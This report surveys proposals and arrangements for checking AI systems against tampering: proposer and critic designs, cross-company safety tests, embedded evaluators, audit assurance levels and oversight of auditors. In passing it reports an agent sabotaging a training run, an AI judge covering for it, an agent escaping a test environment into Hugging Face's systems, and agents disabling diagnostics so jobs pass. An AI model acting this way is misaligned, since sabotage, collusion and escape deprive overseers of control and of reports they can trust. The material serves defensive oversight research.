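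The science fiction writer David Brin argued in *Wired* in 2023 that AI systems should have separate, registered identities and compete with one another, with rewards for exposing one another's misconduct. He bases this on how societies already restrain powerful people, by setting rivals against each other in courts, markets and science. If one system's account of an event conflicted with a rival's, the disagreement would become an accusation that people would have to judge.

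*Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, August 2026) proposes a more detailed design called "engineered heterogeneity". DeBardeleben notes that a human operator who misuses authority can lose a job or a professional reputation, whereas an AI system has nothing comparable to lose. Engineers can retrain it or switch it off afterwards, but that does not deter it beforehand. The design therefore replaces deterrence with checks around the system, and its basic rule is that whatever proposes an action must not be the only reviewer of that action.

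DeBardeleben, of Los Alamos National Laboratory, gives the example of an AI agent that must rescue a failed physics simulation. The agent could get the job to finish by loosening a numerical tolerance or by switching off a diagnostic that was reporting a real problem. Under engineered heterogeneity, one component drafts the change, and a critic examines the draft and the diagnostic evidence behind it. A policy gate holds back sensitive changes until someone approves them, and if the authorisation or context is unclear, no change is made. Another component carries out approved changes in a restricted area, under monitoring. Later, an auditor reads the whole record to see whether a series of individually reasonable steps has weakened the checks or widened the agent's powers.

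A pharmacy service could use two models from different companies. One would propose a dose, and the other would receive the patient's laboratory results and the official leaflet, but not the first model's reasoning. If the two disagreed, the service would send the question to a pharmacist instead of giving an answer.

Using a second AI model to review the first helps only if the second can notice what the first missed. DeBardeleben wants the reviewer to have a different task or independent information, and sometimes to be a separately built system as well. In one case cited in support, from simulated tests at Anthropic, an AI agent sabotaged a training run that it opposed. An AI judge read the record and declined to report the sabotage because it had the same objection to the training. Two models trained on the same poisoned data could also fail in the same way.

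The design is a proposal, and DeBardeleben reports no measurements of how much tampering it would catch. The paper presents it as a way to reduce risk, because more things would have to go wrong before a harmful action got through.

### Rival companies testing each other

In the early summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's publicly available models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed. Both published their results on 27 August.

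Anthropic reported that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 behaved as well as or better than its own models in most of the tests, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely than Claude to cooperate with harmful requests. OpenAI reported that Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy. OpenAI's own reasoning models refused much less often but gave more wrong answers. Each company published at least one comparison that made its own models look worse, which is some evidence that rivalry did not determine the results.

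In the exercise, both companies tested for known kinds of bad behaviour, not for tampering, by sending inputs and reading outputs. These tests would probably have missed a backdoor with an unknown trigger. Each company tested models that the other had already released, not the unreleased versions that the other's staff used.

A company risks less by showing trade secrets to a neutral evaluator than to a competitor, so the evaluator can see more. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed the competitors Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the raw text of their reasoning, and to unpublished information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a single public report.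 The companies decided which non-public information the public report could contain.

### Evaluators who work inside the company

Testers used to receive a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this is too late, because companies use new models internally long before anyone else sees them, and a misaligned model could use that time to poison its successor. Much of the risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether it monitors every place where the model runs, and no test of the finished model can reveal those.

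An incident in July 2026 strengthened this argument. DeBardeleben recounts that an AI agent escaped from a test environment at OpenAI and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data sets. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 of the agent's actions. Apollo Research says that testing only the final version could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development.

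In October 2026, Anthropic began giving a METR team what it calls employee-like access. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it aims to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of a company's systems and the company's own. It adds that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. Anthropic can still require them to remove certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

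A company with the right to redact an audit report can remove much of its content even without a veto. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, states that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other AI developers. Readers therefore have to take much of the reasoning on trust, though METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether any findings depended on it. METR also published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

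METR was also able to disagree with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepts the company's view that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November 2026. Apollo Research will look for models that covertly work against their developers. METR will examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, will review OpenAI's internal tests for deception and similar behaviour. Goodfire, which analyses the internal workings of models, will help monitor and debug training. The four can publish, but OpenAI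 can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Some of the agreements are public in more detail:

| Evaluator and company | Scale | What the evaluator may publish | What the company can keep out |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Results of its risk assessments, without a veto, and the fact that redactions occurred | Sensitive non-public information, including evidence |
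| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Two reports, with an account of their limits and of how redactions affect the conclusions | Confidential information, including evidence, but not findings that are merely unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December 2026 | A report under its own editorial control, including which requests for access OpenAI declined | Intellectual property and other non-public information; all results on internal-only models |

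Apollo Research also agreed not to publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo Research can establish it independently (quoted in Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026). If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo Research can say so. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls such permissions "meta-transparency" and treats them as an essential part of the agreement.

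Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed terms for an outside assessment. OpenAI approves the individual staff members and decides on requests for more access. Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models. This matters for tampering because someone could alter an internal model and then use it to help train the released one, and Transluce could publicly describe only what it found in the released model. However, a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings, and Transluce can take disputes directly to that committee.

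Critics say OpenAI promised outside researchers more access than its pilot provides. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said they would get "employee level" access and that the pilot appears much more restrictive. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but agrees that OpenAI has not fulfilled the pledge. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's, though it expects broader access in a second assessment in early 2027.

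These assessments mostly concern bad behaviour that models pick up in training, rather than hidden changes that someone made on purpose. Evaluators who read training records might well come across tampering by an intruder or a rogue employee, which the company would want them to find. They are less likely to find tampering that the company's leaders approved, because the company decides which records they see.

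### What each level of audit could detect

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to indicate how far readers can trust an audit. The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor relies on the company's claims without verifying them.

| Level | Length and rough cost | Could detect | Could not detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any intentional concealment |
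| 2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Negligence; selective reporting of good test results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Problems in areas not examined; long-running concealment; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs; changes that invalidate earlier findings | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself or involves several parties; tampered hardware |
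| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs and secret systems without safeguards | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

At level 1, the auditor spends a few weeks testing one system and interviewing key staff. Such an audit in April 2025 could not have ruled out the change to Grok's instructions in May. Brundage and colleagues call this problem configuration drift, meaning that the model stays the same while its system prompt, filters or sources change. Level 2 includes some continuous monitoring, and the auditor confirms that users receive the audited model.

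An audit can also mislead because of "portfolio blindness". A company has many versions of its models, including special ones for particular customers, and an auditor may examine only the best-behaved. A clean report on the public chatbot would be accurate but would not cover an altered version supplied to hospitals.

At level 3, the auditor has white-box access to all models and can examine any part of the company. One of its main tools is compute accounting, which tracks what the company's computers were used for. If the declared work accounts for only 90% of the computing power used, the auditor can ask about the rest. This would expose a secret attempt to train a large model, but tampering with an existing one takes much less computing. Compute accounting would not reveal small changes such as the edits to a few neurons that Microsoft described. To find those, the auditor would have to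 compare hashes of the weights and read the access logs. For some simple networks, even full access to the weights cannot reveal a well-made backdoor.

Level 4 assumes that the company is actively trying to deceive. Several audit teams with no shared dependencies would work independently, make surprise inspections and test samples of the hardware for tampering. Brundage and colleagues intend this level to provide the certainty needed to verify an arms control treaty.

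In January 2026, they judged that only level 1 was achievable. They expected level 2 to become possible by the middle of the year. They thought level 3 might follow in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, but only if large investments began soon. The embedded assessments do not fit neatly into the scale. Transluce's six-week assessment is typical of level 1 in length, but Transluce will also see safety documentation that the scale reserves for level 2. None of the published terms meets level 3, which requires authority to examine any system, process or decision.

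Staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce are among the paper's many authors, so some of the people recommending more audits work for organisations that carry them out. But the paper states that the lower audit levels are unlikely to detect fraud. A company would be misusing a level 1 audit if it advertised the audit as proof that nobody had tampered with its model.

### A centre for sharing information about attacks

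An auditor at one company may find an attack method that somebody has already used on another. Banerjee and Aarne want the US Department of Homeland Security to set up a centre through which companies could warn each other. Their proposed members include five developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI), the largest data centre operators, and agencies including the NSA and the FBI.

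Companies would contribute incident reports, technical details of new attacks and early signs of a coordinated campaign. The agencies would share profiles of attackers, unpublished software vulnerabilities and alerts about operations in progress. For example, if one developer found poisoned documents from certain websites, the others could search their own training data for the same documents.

Banks and defence contractors already have arrangements for sharing information, and the US government's AI Action Plan calls for a similar centre on AI. That centre would serve critical industries that use AI, but Banerjee and Aarne want to include AI developers as well. They also ask for an explicit exemption from competition law, which restricts what rivals may tell each other, because the existing exemptions for cybersecurity may not cover attacks such as data poisoning. AI companies already share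 some information through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, but without government participation or the legal protection they would need to share sensitive details.

The centre would mainly help against tampering by outsiders, because a company whose own leaders had ordered the tampering would have no reason to report it. The proposed members are all American and do not include hospitals or other users, so a user who noticed something odd would still need another way to report it.

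### Who audits the auditor?

All of these arrangements depend on the checkers being competent. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) found that human auditors fully identified only 17% of the flaws planted in research records. The best AI model identified 32%, but the difference could be due to chance.

Adding a second auditor helps only if the two tend to miss different things. AI auditors may miss the same things, since even models from different companies share many errors. Human auditors can also share weaknesses. METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a kind of tampering that its methods overlook could go unnoticed at both companies.

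Comparing two auditors' results gives a rough estimate of how many problems both have missed. Suppose auditor A finds 12 problems, auditor B finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. B found half of A's problems, so B probably finds about half of all problems, which suggests a total of 20. Together they found 16, so about four remain. This estimate is reliable only if the auditors work independently. If they tend to miss the same problems, their lists will overlap more and the estimate will be too low. With 9 problems in common, the same calculation gives a total of about 13, which is the number they have already found, so it would suggest they had missed almost nothing even if many problems remained.

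DeBardeleben suggests rotating roles among capable models, so that no model always proposes or always reviews. Rotating audit firms would have a similar effect. Suppose there are five firms and an attacker has corrupted one. If a company picks a firm at random and keeps it, there is a 20% chance that it never has an honest audit. If it picks at random again each year, the chance that the corrupt firm carries out all three audits over three years is 0.2³, or 0.8%, but the chance that it carries out at least one rises to 49%. Rotation therefore limits how long a corrupt auditor can hide something, but it also gives that auditor access to more companies. DeBardeleben acknowledges that rotation does not by itself make reviewers independent.

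An auditor may also have reasons to be lenient, most obviously if it depends on the company's fees. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard contracts, so that companies cannot shop around for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and the companies they audit. From level 3 upwards, they say, someone other than the audited company must fund the audit. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, although OpenAI covers its computing costs and provides devices and office space.

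Separate funding does not remove every conflict of interest. An unpaid evaluator still needs the company's permission to return, and may be tempted to soften this year's report in the hope of wider access next year. Goodfire's position is less clear. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz compares the arrangement to contract work. Mowshowitz also cites a news report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. That refusal is some evidence of its independence, but an evaluator that a company might buy has a financial reason to stay on good terms with it.

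A dishonest company could also target the auditor's tools. Embedded evaluators often work on equipment that the company supplies. This protects trade secrets, but it could let the company see what the evaluators are looking for and prepare its records to match, much as providers can recognise and game other audits. If an auditor used the company's model to search the company's logs, a tampered model might leave out the evidence of tampering. Brundage and colleagues want secure test environments in which the audited company can neither observe nor influence the tests.

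Planted test cases can show whether an auditor still works. DeBardeleben recommends deliberately making a risky change to a system to see whether its monitor catches the change. Banerjee and Aarne propose a similar, larger exercise in which security firms attack copies of a developer's training systems. The attackers start with full access and knowledge of the defences, then lose these advantages round by round. The exercise uses copies because an attack on a real training run could ruin it and waste millions of dollars.

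An auditor who finds all ten planted cases of tampering could still miss a quarter of such cases in general. The planted cases must also resemble the tampering that matters. A corrupt auditor who ignores only one provider's changes will pass every test that involves other providers, so whoever plants the cases must put some in that provider's records without telling the provider or the auditor.

Someone also has to organise these tests and act on the results. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit companies listed on US stock exchanges. It would be a nonprofit with the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and its standards would need government approval. Although the inspector could be corrupted too, an attacker would have to corrupt both it and the auditor, and keep both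 quiet, which is harder than corrupting one. The safeguard is weakest when every layer shares an interest. For example, a government that wanted a model to favour its own policies might have little reason to support a body that would expose this.

Auditors can also do harm by accusing someone falsely. A provider accused of tampering could lose customers even if the accusation later proved wrong, and a rival would profit. When tampering is rare, most alarms are false even with a good test, so publishing every suspicion would often harm innocent providers. Brin's proposal to reward AI systems for exposing one another increases this danger unless false accusations are penalized. Suppose an accuser gains *r* for a correct accusation and loses *c* for a wrong one. Accusing is worthwhile when the probability of being right exceeds *c*/(*r* + *c*). With no penalty, any suspicion is worth reporting.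 With a penalty nine times the reward, an accuser needs to be more than 90% sure, but many true suspicions will go unreported.

Rivals may also accuse each other too rarely. Two companies that test each other's models can each retaliate against an accusation, and neither benefits from a scandal that damages trust in AI generally. An outside auditor has less to gain from exaggerating problems or staying silent about them.

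Brundage and colleagues would give companies a formal chance to correct factual errors before publication, without letting them influence the conclusions, and would send disputes over access to an independent mediator. If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditor should count the refusal against it. An accuser can also supply the exact inputs and outputs so that others can repeat the test. This is easy when a chatbot brings up South Africa in every conversation, but much harder when the evidence consists of confidential training records that the accused company has the right to redact.
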